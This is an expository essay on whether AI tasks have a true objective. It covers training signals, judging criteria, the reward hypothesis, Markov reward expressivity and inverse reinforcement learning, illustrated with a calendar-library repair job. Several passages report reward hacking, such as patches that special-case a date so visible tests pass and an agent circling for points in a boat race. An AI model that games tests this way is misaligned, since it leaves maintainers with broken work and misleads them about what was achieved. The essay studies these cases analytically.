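# Does every task have a true objective? Training signals, judging criteria and the intended problem

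## The training signal, the judging criterion and the intended problem

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, often refer to a task's "true objective", meaning the goal the designers really have, as opposed to the one they managed to write down. On the usual picture, training approximates the true objective, evaluation measures it, and a system misbehaves when it has learned to pursue something else. Many cases seem to fit this picture. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of surprising AI behaviour from the work of more than 100 researchers, and many of them concern systems that did what the task literally specified but not what its designers intended. But a system can fail to do what its designers intended even if no complete statement of their intention exists. Whether every task has a true objective,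 and whether anyone could work it out from evidence, are open questions, and they are hard to discuss while "the objective" has at least three meanings.

### One repair job, three objectives

Suppose volunteers maintain a software library for calendar arithmetic. A user reports that the library crashes when asked for the date one month after 31 January. The maintainers give an AI system the report and ten automatic tests, short programs that run the code and compare its output with an expected answer. In one of the tests, the expected answer is 28 February. The system's developers have trained it to increase the number of such visible tests that pass. Afterwards, an evaluator runs further tests that the system never saw and counts the repair as a success if they all pass.

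The *optimised signal* is the quantity that training or instructions push a system to increase, here the number of visible tests passed. The *judging criterion* is whatever determines afterwards whether the system did well. Here it is the hidden tests, but elsewhere it may be a metric or a human reviewer. The *intended problem* is what the people who set the task wanted done, including what they did not write down. These maintainers want the crash fixed, which is all the bug report mentions, but they also want code that the next volunteer can read, unchanged results for programs that already rely on the library, and tests that still check the code.

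A patch (a proposed change to the code) that returns 28 February whenever the input is 31 January passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones if any of them uses a leap year. A cruder patch might catch every error and return the last day of the following month. It could pass both sets of tests, but the maintainers would still reject it because a nonsensical input such as 45 January would now return a date instead of an error. The hidden tests can also fail a patch that the maintainers would gladly accept, for example if one of them requires a warning to use particular wording that the bug report never mentioned.

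AI safety experiments have separated the training signal from the judging criterion since at least 2017. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test environments, grids of at most ten cells by ten. Each has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden "performance function", which the researchers use to grade the agent. In one grid, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal, but a movable box blocks its path. The performance function deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves it in a corner, because nobody can then move the box back.

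Leike and colleagues treat the performance function as the "ground truth", yet they concede that one of their functions only approximates the property they were after, safe interruptibility, which means that an agent neither seeks nor avoids being switched off. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the grids. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on the hidden function in the interruption grid, about the maximum, against −1.64 on the reward it could observe. According to its written reasoning, the model took the interruption tile for an item to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that it had picked the item up. An agent that accepts interruption for that reason is hardly what the designers had in mind, so a criterion can be hidden from the system and still differ from the intended problem.

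Much of the intended problem goes unwritten. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, treats this as a version of the principal–agent problem from economics. A principal (say, a car owner) delegates a task to an agent (a mechanic) whose interests may differ and who knows things the principal does not. LaCroix attributes most of the difficulty to this unequal information. If neither side had private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled the agent completely, even if their interests conflicted. In the repair job, each side lacks information the other has. The maintainers know which other programs depend on the library, but they may only skim the agent's patch. Unequal information explains why a task description falls short of what the maintainers want, but it leaves open whether they have a complete set of wants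 that a longer description could have conveyed.

### Reward, policy and expected return

Most of the debate uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to make its total numerical reward large. A *reward function*, R, is a rule that gives a number to each step or outcome. A *policy*, π, is a rule for what to do in each situation, possibly with some randomness. The *return* of a single run is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. The same policy can lead to different runs, so the measure of a policy is its *expected return*, J_R(π), the average return over all the runs it could produce.

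In the repair job, let R give one point for each visible test that passes. Policy A's patch passes all ten tests 80% of the time and six tests the rest of the time, so its expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. Policy B's patch always passes nine, so its expected return is 9. R therefore ranks A above B, though a maintainer who values dependable work might well prefer B.

Every reward function ranks all policies this way, from best to worst with ties allowed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions equivalent when they produce the same order. Giving two points per test instead of one changes the returns to 18.4 and 18, but not what the system should do. So asking for the one true reward function only makes sense if equivalent reward functions count as the same.

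A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. The visible and hidden tests are both proxies. In ordinary speech, the thing a proxy stands in for can be as vague as "good software", but in the formal literature it is nearly always a second reward function, called the true objective.

### How "true reward" entered the definitions

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function behind behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, so they allowed from the start that there could be several. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert driver is trying to maximise some "true" reward function (the quotation marks are theirs). They wrote that they could drive competently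 but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well, and that the true one might be personal happiness. They also described the whole field of reinforcement learning as resting on the "presupposition" that the reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

Later definitions included the assumption that a true objective exists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) starts from a designer with a "perhaps informally specified" objective, and a page later discusses limited access to "the true objective function". *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision problem whose components include a true reward function and a corruption function, which turns true rewards into the rewards the agent observes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell,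 Milli and colleagues, 2017) lists the true reward first in its definition of the reward designer's problem, and makes recovering it the goal.

Recent papers still posit a true objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) assumes a function that expresses the designer's preferences by giving every outcome a value between −1 and 1. One of its examples is a coding agent whose proxy reward counts the unit tests it passes. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) extends the scheme to agents already in use, treating the prompt as the proxy reward and the user's latent intent as the true one. It describes that intent as a mental model of the desired system, including the alternatives the user rejected and why. This seems to describe accurately what users have in mind. But a mental model of a program is not a score for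 every possible program, and the paper gives no argument for moving from one to the other.

Assuming a true reward is reasonable in a theorem about proxies, which requires something fixed to compare the proxy with. In a simulation, researchers can define that reward themselves. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, defines it in a traffic environment as the negative of total commute time. Results about a reward defined this way are sound, but they are not evidence that the maintainers of a calendar library have a true reward too. Leike and colleagues nearly concede this when they say that in real cases the performance function would be only implicit in the behaviour the designer wants, and inaccessible to the designer. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that maximising some reward function is "often taken for granted", and cite several authors who have doubts.

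Marklund and colleagues start from the common premise that human preferences are too complex to codify. This premise doesn't settle whether every task has a true objective either, since preferences could be hard to codify because the objective is very long or because there isn't one.

### Existence, uniqueness and recoverability

The strong claim is that some tasks have no unique recoverable objective. It is true if, for at least one task, no objective exists, more than one exists, or the objective can't be recovered. People can therefore agree on the strong claim while disagreeing about which of these conditions holds and for which tasks.

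Denying *existence* means claiming that no single ranking or score of outcomes completely captures the intended problem. Suppose the maintainers receive two good patches, a three-line fix and a careful rewrite that also removes some related faults, and prefer neither. The rewrite's author then improves it slightly by tidying the comments, and they still have no preference. If they had valued the two patches exactly equally, this improvement would have made them prefer the rewrite. A score can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A milder denial accepts that the maintainers have a complete ranking but holds that no reward function of the usual kind can express it. This is an objection to the notation, and richer notation might answer it.

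Someone who denies *uniqueness* accepts that complete rankings are available but thinks there is more than one. In the calendar library, for example, one month after 31 January is 28 February in an ordinary year. One month after that could be 28 March, or it could be 31 March because the series began at a month's end. A simple date calculator might need the first answer and a billing program the second. If the maintainers have never thought about it, one complete ranking of patches favours 28 March, another favours 31 March, and both fit everything the maintainers have said or wanted. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes a similar predicament in reward design, where trial and error may leave several technically workable reward definitions that reflect different views of the designer's role. Even a textbook case of a misspecified reward can leave the true reward somewhat open.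 In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon collecting points and lost every race. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the true reward there might be based on the boat's final position or on its finishing time, depending on what the designers intended. A boat that wins slowly by obstructing its rivals does well on the first and badly on the second. The circling agent does badly on both, which is perhaps why nobody had to choose between them.

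*Recoverability* fails when there is one true objective but the available evidence is not enough to identify it. The maintainers have rejected every patch that made the library depend on outside code, perhaps because they object to such dependence, or perhaps because those patches happened to be badly written. They once accepted a sloppy patch late on a Friday, and the record does not show whether they wanted it or were tired. Everitt and colleagues describe an extreme case. If nothing limits how observed rewards may differ from true ones, then every true reward has a mirror image, high where the first is low, that could have produced the same observations, and no agent can be relied on to do well. Solving this requires an assumption about how observed rewards relate to true ones, which has to come from outside the observed rewards.

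A method can perform well without recovering the objective. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never identifies that reward. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The denials call for different responses. More evidence may help if the objective exists but is hidden, though it will not help if the maintainers have left the question of 31 March open, because then somebody has to decide it.

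### A weaker rule

A more modest rule, which doesn't depend on settling these questions, is that nobody should assume the optimised signal or the judging criterion covers the whole intended problem. Anyone who claims that it does has to argue for it. Someone could argue, for example, that a score of +1 for a win covers the task of playing chess because winning is all there is to the game. An evaluator who says that the system has fixed the calendar library because the hidden tests passed needs a similar argument.

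People who firmly believe in a true objective can accept the rule, and some of them helped argue for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that a designed reward is an observation about what the designer wants and should not be treated as the definition of it. In their example, a robot's designer considered only grass and dirt, but the robot then meets lava, and the written reward contains nothing useful about lava. Sceptics about the true objective accept the rule for a different reason. If the maintainers' preferences leave some pairs of patches unranked, any single score must decide cases that they left open, so it misdescribes the intended problem however carefully it is built.

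The rule does not imply the strong claim, though. Every case of a system gaming its tests is a reason to distrust tests, but someone who believes in a true objective can cite the same cases. The strong claim needs a different kind of evidence, and the main positions differ on what kind.

One position is that every goal can be written as the maximisation of expected total reward. Its critics give examples of goals that cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. Another position is that the objective exists and a system can infer it well enough from demonstrations, corrections and imperfect reward functions. A third is that behaviour alone never identifies a single objective, because the same actions fit many combinations of a goal and a *planner*, the fallible process by which a person turns goals into actions. A more radical view is that many tasks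 have no single objective, because the people who set them have *incomplete preferences*, which leave some pairs of options neither ranked nor equal. Those who adopt the weaker rule as a working method set the strong claim aside and ask how far each score is evidence about what it is meant to measure, a property that psychologists call *construct validity*. There is also a dispute, only partly about words, over whether "reward hacking" still means anything if there is no true objective for the hacking to defeat.

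## Whether every goal can be written as a reward

The most fully developed case for a true objective in every task is the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is well described as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. On this view, the maintainers of the calendar library have a reward function whether or not they can write it down. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes the hypothesis as central to current reinforcement learning theory.

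Sutton's wording leaves open what a goal is and what would count as describing one well. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) stated the hypothesis precisely and proved which goals it is true of. A *history* is the sequence of observations and actions up to some point. In the repair job, it includes what the agent read, what it changed and which tests passed. The paper defines a goal as a preference between histories or, since results are uncertain, between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to histories. One policy is better than another if, from some length of history onwards, it always produces the preferred lottery.

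A designer with a goal may see more than the agent does, so Bowling and colleagues extend the result to histories of the designer's observations. The maintainers' preferences can then depend on user complaints that the agent never reads.

### Four axioms for a utility

Four of the conditions come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A ⪰ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B means that the two are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

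- *Completeness*: for any A and B, A ⪰ B or B ⪰ A, or both. The maintainers can compare any two lotteries, even if the verdict is a tie.
- *Transitivity*: if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ⪰ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ⪰ pB + (1 − p)C. If the maintainers preferred the rewrite to the three-line fix, they would also prefer a 30% chance of the rewrite to a 30% chance of the fix, provided the other 70% was the same either way.
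- *Continuity*: if A ⪰ B ⪰ C, then for some probability p, pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function u represents them. That is, A ⪰ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible histories. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant to it gives another function that represents the same preferences in this way, and no other change does. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom.

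### From a utility to a reward

A utility function scores whole histories. A Markov reward has to score each step without regard to what came before, which requires a fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues call it *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the lottery A with t placed in front of it. The axiom requires that putting t first multiplies the strength of any preference by a fixed factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. Preferences have no units in which to state their strength, but indifference between lotteries can do the same job:

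1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A, for all A and B.

When γ(t) = 1, both sides are fair coin tosses. One gives A after a delay or B at once, and the other gives B after a delay or A at once. Being indifferent between them means not minding whether the step t delays A or B, even if A is much better.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function u, with u = 0 for the empty history, obeys

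u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, where r is a Markov reward. The proof is short. The first four axioms supply u, and setting the empty history to zero uses up the freedom to add a constant. Define r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of t alone. Now apply the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B, take utilities of both sides and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). The equation drops out.

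Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives a sum of rewards with later ones discounted, r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Suppose t is a day's wait for a review, with r(t) = −1 and γ(t) = ½, and patches A and B are worth 10 and 4. After the wait they are worth 4 and 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 3. Each lottery in the axiom now gives its delayed patch with probability ⅔ and has an expected value of 4.

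The preferences determine r up to multiplication by a positive number. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that computes r and γ by sorting short histories and finding the break-even gambles between them. So if the maintainers could answer every question about lotteries, and their answers obeyed the axioms, they would have a true objective and a program could compute it.

### The robot that may circle either way

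Two years earlier, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had looked for goals that no Markov reward can express. They imagined a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of individual runs. For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments can't be expressed by any Markov reward. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a shorter account of the same work, give the example of a robot that should travel all the way round a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise.

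A ring of four cells is enough to show why this fails. The cells are north, east, south and west, and the robot starts in the north and moves one cell clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. A policy that depends only on the current cell assigns one of these two directions to each cell, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such policies. Alice accepts two of them, always clockwise and always anticlockwise. Under each of the other fourteen, the robot ends up moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever. She needs a reward that ranks the two circling policies equal first and the rest below them.

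Suppose she has found such a reward. Always going clockwise is then optimal from the north cell. That route passes through every cell, and if it weren't optimal from one of them, the robot could raise its total reward by switching to a better route there. So always going clockwise is optimal from every cell. The same is true of always going anticlockwise, so both moves are optimal in every cell. Any policy that makes an optimal move in every cell is itself optimal, so all sixteen policies tie.

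Changing the rewards does not help. If Alice gives a reward of 1 for every move, shuttling earns as much as circling. If she lowers the reward for an anticlockwise move from the east cell, to discourage robots from turning back there, a robot that has been going anticlockwise all along also earns less.

Bowling and colleagues trace failures of this type to the fifth axiom. Let A be a clockwise move from the east cell and B an anticlockwise one. Alice prefers A if the robot has just arrived from the north, by a step t, and B if it has just arrived from the south, by a step t′. Under the theorem's equation, the first preference requires u(A) > u(B), while the second requires u(B) > u(A).

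Such tasks don't have to be specially contrived. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 sets at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal. Such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a given task in a given finite environment has a suitable reward, and to construct the reward if it does.

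### Trade-offs, risk and the ability to go back

How damaging these results are depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, a Markov reward can always express it by giving 1 for the action that policy would take and 0 for any other. They prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Under this stricter definition, they show that Markov rewards fail for almost all tasks in three broad classes.

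The first is tasks with several objectives. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can express such a task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose the maintainers score policies for correctness and readability, and judge each policy by the lower of its two scores. One policy scores (10, 0), another (0, 10) and a third (4, 4), so the third is best. But under any positive weights, at least one of the first two has a higher weighted sum than the third. If both weights are 1, the first two each total 10 and the third totals 8.

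Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Skalse and Abate compare a sure reward of 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. A cautious person may prefer the sure 5, and economists would usually represent this with a utility that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total. The sure thing is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. But no Markov reward has the square root of the old total as its new total. The first point would have to add 1 and the second only 0.41, and a reward that depends on the latest step alone cannot register how many points came before. Skalse and Abate prove that if a second Markov reward ranks all conceivable runs as the first does, its totals can differ from the first's only by a positive multiple and a constant. (The proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5, which covers nearly all practical uses.)

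Their third class, which is new, is the *modal* task, which concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start" is a modal instruction, and so is a maintainer's request that a change should always be easy to undo. An agent can satisfy either without ever going back. In any one known environment, the designer can write an ordinary reward that penalises the states from which there is no return. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the modal element makes no real difference. Skalse and Abate think that having to fit the reward to a known environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to set tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. This seems right as an argument about practice, but it is weaker as an argument against the existence of an objective, since the modal instruction still ranks the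 policies in each environment.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

Defenders of the reward hypothesis have a good reply to the circling robot. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the latest step, and nothing in Sutton's wording requires that. Bowling and colleagues point out that the first four axioms are enough if rewards may depend on everything that has happened. Write h·t for the history h followed by the step t, and define the reward for t as the change in utility it brings:

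r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The sum of these rewards over a run adds each intermediate utility once and subtracts it once, leaving the utility of the whole run minus that of the empty history. The empty history's utility is the same for every run, so the total ranks lotteries over histories exactly as u does.

For the robot, u can count the moves that continue in the same direction as the move before. Then r is 1 for continuing and 0 for turning back, and the two ways of circling tie for first place. The robot needs to remember only its previous move, so Alice could add that move to the robot's description of its situation and go back to a Markov reward. The cautious gambler needs to remember a running total. In general, the agent or whoever gives the reward might need the complete history, and Bowling and colleagues warn that this may be impossible for any bounded agent or observer.

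An objective can depend on more than one step without depending on the whole history, but such objectives have drawbacks too. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective, including formulas of temporal logic and "reward machines", which keep track of a task's stages. It concludes that no method can both express most of what the others can and be straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Several popular methods can each express a task that the others cannot.

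A history includes only what happened, so modal tasks need a different extension. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) deals with a parallel case, in which the value of a result depends on what would have happened under another choice. For example, a doctor might think a death worse if a different treatment would have saved the patient. Critics had objected that such preferences violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The paper proves that the preferences satisfy the axioms when each outcome includes the results of the alternatives as well as the actual result. The violations appear only when outcomes are defined by actual results alone.

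The same move would help with another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which Alice cares what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Under Bowling and colleagues' assumptions, this preference is not legitimate because the two policies she distinguishes lead to identical histories. But a maintainer could reasonably have such a preference. Two patches may behave identically on every date that users ever enter, even though one would delete the user's calendar if someone typed 30 February.

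These extensions answer the counterexamples that depend on the latest step, but they do not add to the evidence that a true objective exists. The formula for r(t;h) contains u, so only someone who already has a utility function can use it. Richer outcomes also make the first axiom harder to satisfy, because Alice must now be able to compare any two lotteries over complete records of events, perhaps including events that never took place.

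### One preference, many reward functions

Even if the maintainers' preferences satisfy every axiom, they may not determine a single reward function. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, address this by comparing goals to language. An active sentence and its passive counterpart differ in syntax (form) but have the same semantics (meaning). Abel and Ho propose that rewards belong to the syntax of a goal, and that their meaning is a preference between policies. A reward of 7 has meaning only when combined with a rule for combining rewards into a value and a rule for turning values into preferences.

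One of their examples is a run with rewards 2, −1, 0 and 4. Another run might have rewards 3, 0, 0 and 0. If the rewards are added up, the first run scores higher, 5 to 3. If each reward has half the weight of the one before, the first run is worth 2 − 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 2 and the second is still worth 3, so the second scores higher.

Conversely, the same preference can fit different reward functions, which is why Abel and Ho say that a preference under-determines a reward function. Suppose the maintainers care only about how many faults the agent fixes. If the rule is to add up the rewards, the right sequence for three repairs is 1, 1, 1. If the rule is to take the last number received, as with a scoreboard, the right sequence is 1, 2, 3. Both sequences express the same preference, which doesn't determine which rule to use.

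This is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' result that r is unique up to scale, because their theorem fixes the rule for combining rewards in advance, as a discounted sum, and starts from unusually detailed preferences. *Reward shaping* shows how much the detail matters. A designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over n steps with a constant discount factor γ, the discounted additions sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero, and the second is the same for all policies that start in the same state. The policies therefore keep their ranking, although the new reward function is not a multiple of the old one. Bowling and colleagues can rule out such changes because they begin with preferences over finite histories of every length, where the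 first term has not yet vanished and can change the order.

The added reward has to take exactly the right form. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner counts getting slower as a loss, the most rewarding plan is to keep slowing down and improving again.

Someone who believes in a true objective can count all the equivalent rewards as one, so their number is not a serious problem for that view. But it suggests that the true objective, if there is one, is the ranking. A reward function is one way of writing the ranking down, and designers usually choose it because it is convenient to compute with.

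### The disputed conditions

The converse of the theorem also holds. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) stress in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that any goal written as a Markov reward must obey all five axioms. Letting the reward depend on history removes only the fifth. Bowling and colleagues argue that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so experiments in which people make inconsistent choices do not by themselves refute the other four. The more serious objections concern goals that seem reasonable but break an axiom.

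Continuity fails when one consideration takes absolute priority. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) analyse an outcome so bad that no improvement elsewhere could justify any added chance of it. The maintainers might feel this way about corrupting users' data. They prefer an excellent safe patch to a mediocre safe patch, but they would choose the mediocre one if the excellent one carried even a one-in-a-billion risk of corruption. There is then no break-even probability. The other three axioms still guarantee a score, but the score is a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Two numbers are enough here: the probability of safety, then the expected quality given safety. The maintainers' ranking is complete, so they have a true objective, but a single number cannot express it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that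 objectives that cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice.

Independence fails for goals with a budget. Suppose the maintainers want as many faults fixed as possible, provided that date conversions take no more than 10 milliseconds on average. Patch A fixes 5 faults and takes 10 milliseconds. Patch B fixes 8 but takes 11, so they prefer A. Patch C fixes none and takes 9. Now suppose they can toss a coin between A and C or between B and C. The first toss averages 2.5 faults fixed and 9.5 milliseconds, and the second averages 4 faults fixed and 10 milliseconds. Both meet the limit, so they now prefer the toss that includes B. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can violate both independence and continuity, and conclude that such objectives do not always fit their definition of a goal. One could equally conclude that the definition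 is too narrow, since engineers work to average budgets all the time.

The independence axiom can be applied more or less broadly. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a reward and a discount from preferences while applying the axiom only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour, which violates the full axiom but follows naturally from this narrower version.

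Disputes over continuity and independence are mostly about what form the objective takes. Completeness matters more, because without it there is no full ranking to express in any notation. All 17 methods that Subramani and colleagues compared rank every pair of policies, so replacing rewards with temporal logic or reward machines does not remove the completeness assumption.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some philosophers and economists think people's preferences often fail this requirement, for instance when the options serve values with no common measure. If the maintainers' preferences fail it for the three-line fix and the careful rewrite, then by the theorem's "only if" no reward function represents their preferences, even one with unlimited memory. Anyone using the theorem to prove that the maintainers have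 a true objective must first show that they can rank every pair of lotteries over repairs, which is most of what the sceptic disputes.

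## The case that the objective can be inferred from evidence

Suppose the maintainers of the calendar library have a complete ranking of possible repairs but have never written it down. The patches they write, the patches they reject and the tests they add are all evidence of that ranking. On the optimistic view, a system can infer the ranking from this evidence, as long as it knows how the ranking produced the evidence. For example, it might know that the maintainers usually pick the better of two patches but make mistakes more often when the two are close. How much the system can learn from the evidence is then a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it. If nobody knows what kinds of mistakes the maintainers make, the problem is different and harder.

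### Working back from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner records how often a demonstrator takes each action in each state and where the actions lead. It then searches for a reward function under which this behaviour would be optimal or nearly optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the idea to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour.

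A learner can copy a demonstrator without knowing the reward, but predicting what the demonstrator would do in new circumstances is harder. Cao and colleagues explain why with an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so a model fitted to old decisions goes wrong when the circumstances change. The maintainers may wait a week for a second reviewer in a quiet month but accept a patch at once before a release, even though their goals haven't changed.

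Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits anything the demonstrator does. For any reward function, adding 3 at every step leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that all runs have the same length or never end. Rescaling the rewards by a positive factor also leaves it unchanged. So does potential shaping, R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because the added terms cancel over a run except at the start and end.

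Suppose an agent has finished a patch. It can submit the patch now for a reward of 1, or wait one step for a review, with no reward for that step, and then submit it for 1.2. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and put a potential of 10 on the waiting state and 0 everywhere else. Under the shaped reward, moving into the waiting state earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and submitting from there earns 1.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −8.8. Submitting at once still earns 1. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−8.8) = 1.08 under the shaped one, so waiting is better by 0.08 in both cases.

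Now suppose the agent is less patient, with γ reduced to 0.5, and both sets of rewards stay the same. Under the original reward, waiting is worth 0.6 and the agent should submit at once. Under the shaped reward, waiting is worth 9 + 0.5 × (−8.8) = 4.6 and the agent should still wait. The additions no longer cancel because the shaping used the old discount factor. A learner that had observed only the patient agent could not have known which reward was right, and could have been badly wrong about what the impatient agent should do.

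### What a second situation adds

Cao and colleagues study demonstrators who mostly choose well but vary their choices. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for variety, and a number λ sets the size of the bonus. Its best policy takes action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking a and then continuing well, and V(s) is the value of being in s. Better actions are more frequent, and the frequencies show by how much they are better. With λ = 1, the agent takes an action about 2.7 times as often as an alternative worth one point less.

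Even perfect knowledge of these frequencies does not settle the reward. Choose any numbers v(s) as the values of the states. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward fits both those values and the observed policy:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. Choosing a different v changes the reward by potential shaping. With 10 states and 5 actions, for example, there are 50 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only 4 independent numbers per state, or 40 in total. That leaves 10 free numbers, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can vary only by shaping and in situations that the demonstrator never reaches.

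Econometricians found the same gap in models of how people choose over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains one response, which is to pick one reward from the set by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one by least squares. A convention gives the learner a definite target to estimate, but it isn't evidence that the demonstrator had that reward.

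Watching the same demonstrator in a second situation does provide evidence. In the submit-or-wait example with λ = 1, the patient agent waits about 52% of the time. When γ falls to 0.5, the agent would wait about 40% of the time under the original reward and about 97% under the shaped reward. A learner that sees both the patient and the impatient agent can rule out the shaped reward.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. If two agents have the same reward but different discount factors, or are in sufficiently different environments, then either no reward fits both agents or the evidence determines the reward up to an added constant. "Sufficiently different" means, roughly, that shaping in one situation never changes the reward in the same way as shaping in the other, unless one of the potentials is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized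 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if two such shapings coincided, the shaped and unshaped rewards would both fit everything the learner had seen. With 10 states and 5 actions, a coincidence would have to satisfy 50 equations with only 20 unknowns, so it is unlikely if the actions have varied effects.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated problem of that size. They first fitted rewards to the policy for γ = 0.95, using six random starting points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were still wrong. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the procedure consistently found the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

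Few people have two known discount factors, but a deadline can serve the same purpose. Close to the deadline, a person's choices mostly reflect immediate rewards, while earlier choices also reflect later rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent's behaviour up to a deadline can determine the reward up to a constant. For this to hold, the reward must not change over time, the learner must know what the final state is worth, and the actions must again have varied enough effects.

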